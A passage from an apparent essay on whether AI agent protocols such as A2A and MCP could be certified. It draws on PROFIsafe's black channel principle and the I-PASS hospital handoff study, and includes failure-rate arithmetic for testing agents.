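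PROFIsafe, one of the protocols in this family, puts its countermeasures in a separate layer at each end and relies on nothing in between, which engineers call the black channel principle. Assessors therefore don't have to approve every cable and switch. If no valid message arrives in time, the machine goes into a safe state, usually by stopping.

Certification separates roughly the same objects as the table above. Experts assess the protocol, and each device needs its own tests and a safety assessment by a body such as TÜV. Whoever builds the complete machine remains responsible for its safety, because a certified device can't make a badly designed machine safe.

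The standard also limits how often communication may fail. At safety level SIL 3, a continuously operating safety function may have fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, and communication should use at most 1% of that:

$$0.01 \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Engineers can calculate such a rate because they know how checksums behave when bits change at random, but nobody has a comparable model of how often a language model will misread a sentence. PROFIsafe also protects only the message. If a sensor measures the wrong temperature, the protocol will deliver the wrong value intact, as A2A would have delivered the 5000.

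Agent protocols could still borrow the idea of a safe state from factory engineering. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the executor went ahead unless the handoff stated a blocker or a duty to check. A factory engineer would probably reverse that rule, so that the executor waits if the handoff's stop status is missing or unreadable.

### A handoff tested on patients

A doctor going off duty has to explain a patient's condition to another doctor, so hospitals can't reduce a handoff to checksums either. I-PASS is a procedure for these conversations. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

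Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested it at nine children's hospitals in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They compared 10,740 admissions before and after its introduction:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

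Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The last row is a check, since a better handoff shouldn't change it much, and it didn't change significantly. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The trial didn't assign hospitals at random, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the results. The hospitals also introduced I-PASS together with training, observation of handoffs and a campaign to change habits, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the mnemonic itself. Errors didn't fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. But the study did measure whether patients came to less harm, and it covered many different pairs of doctors.

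The receiver's synthesis looks especially useful for agents, because it shows the sender part of what the receiver understood. If the payments agent had been required to reply "I will refund 5,000 dollars for order A-1093" and wait for confirmation, the support agent could have caught the mistake. Conformance tests could check that the payments agent replies and waits, but they couldn't ensure that the support agent reads the reply properly, so the rule would also need a trial that counts wrong refunds.

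### The argument for certifying agent protocols

The case for certification depends on six premises:

1. Some failures come from the rules of an exchange, so improving one agent won't reliably prevent them.
2. The rules can state requirements that an outsider can check.
3. A program that passes the checks will go on behaving that way in use.
4. Programs that pass separately will also work together.
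5. Systems that follow the rules do less harm than systems that don't.
6. Some body can issue the certificate and withdraw it when things change.

If all six hold, a shop could use certificates to decide which payments agents to connect to, without negotiating with every supplier.

The refund schema and the experiments on lost approvals support the premise that rules can cause failures. An outsider can check a requirement by fixing the intended result in advance and comparing it with the agent's action, as Sun and colleagues did with forbidden actions. Critics are more likely to dispute this than the premise, on the grounds that the requirements that matter concern meaning, which isn't observable. They are right about the agent beliefs in FIPA's requirements, but agents' owners mostly care about meaning because of its effects, and a payment or a deleted file is observable. The test only works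 for requirements that a specification states precisely, so a certificate would have to leave out "use good judgement about unusual refunds".

Another objection is that models change. A software kit behaves the same way until somebody edits it, but the company behind the payments agent can replace its model overnight. Even an unchanged model varies from run to run, so a few successes prove little. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

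$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 wrong payments in 10,000 refunds. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and each new model would need a new test. This is a strong objection to certifying a deployed system permanently. It is a weak objection to certifying a specification, because a unit missing from a schema is missing whichever model uses it. It also matters less for checks in ordinary code, such as a program that blocks any payment above the price of the order.

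Much of the practical appeal of conformance testing comes from the premise that separately tested programs will work together. With 20 clients and 30 servers, testing each program once takes 50 tests, while testing every pair takes 600. But the formal studies of combined protocols found that combinations can fail even when each part complies, and nobody can test every chain of agents. Factory systems address this by depending as little as possible on what lies between the two ends. Agents could do the same by carrying the user's restriction unchanged and checking it at the moment of action, much as Xu and colleagues checked actions against the original request.

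The premise about harm has the least evidence. No agent protocol appears to have had a trial like the one for I-PASS, which for agents would mean counting real damage before and after the protocol's introduction across many independently built agents. The benchmarks that compare protocols mostly measure speed, cost and recovery.

MCP's working group could issue the certificate. It has the expertise and a procedure for moving kits down a tier, but it isn't independent of the project. An outside body would need access to both companies' agents and a rule for which changes require new tests. It would also have to state what the certificate doesn't cover. A shop manager who sees "certified" beside a payments agent's name will probably assume that refunds will be correct, even if the certificate covers only message format.
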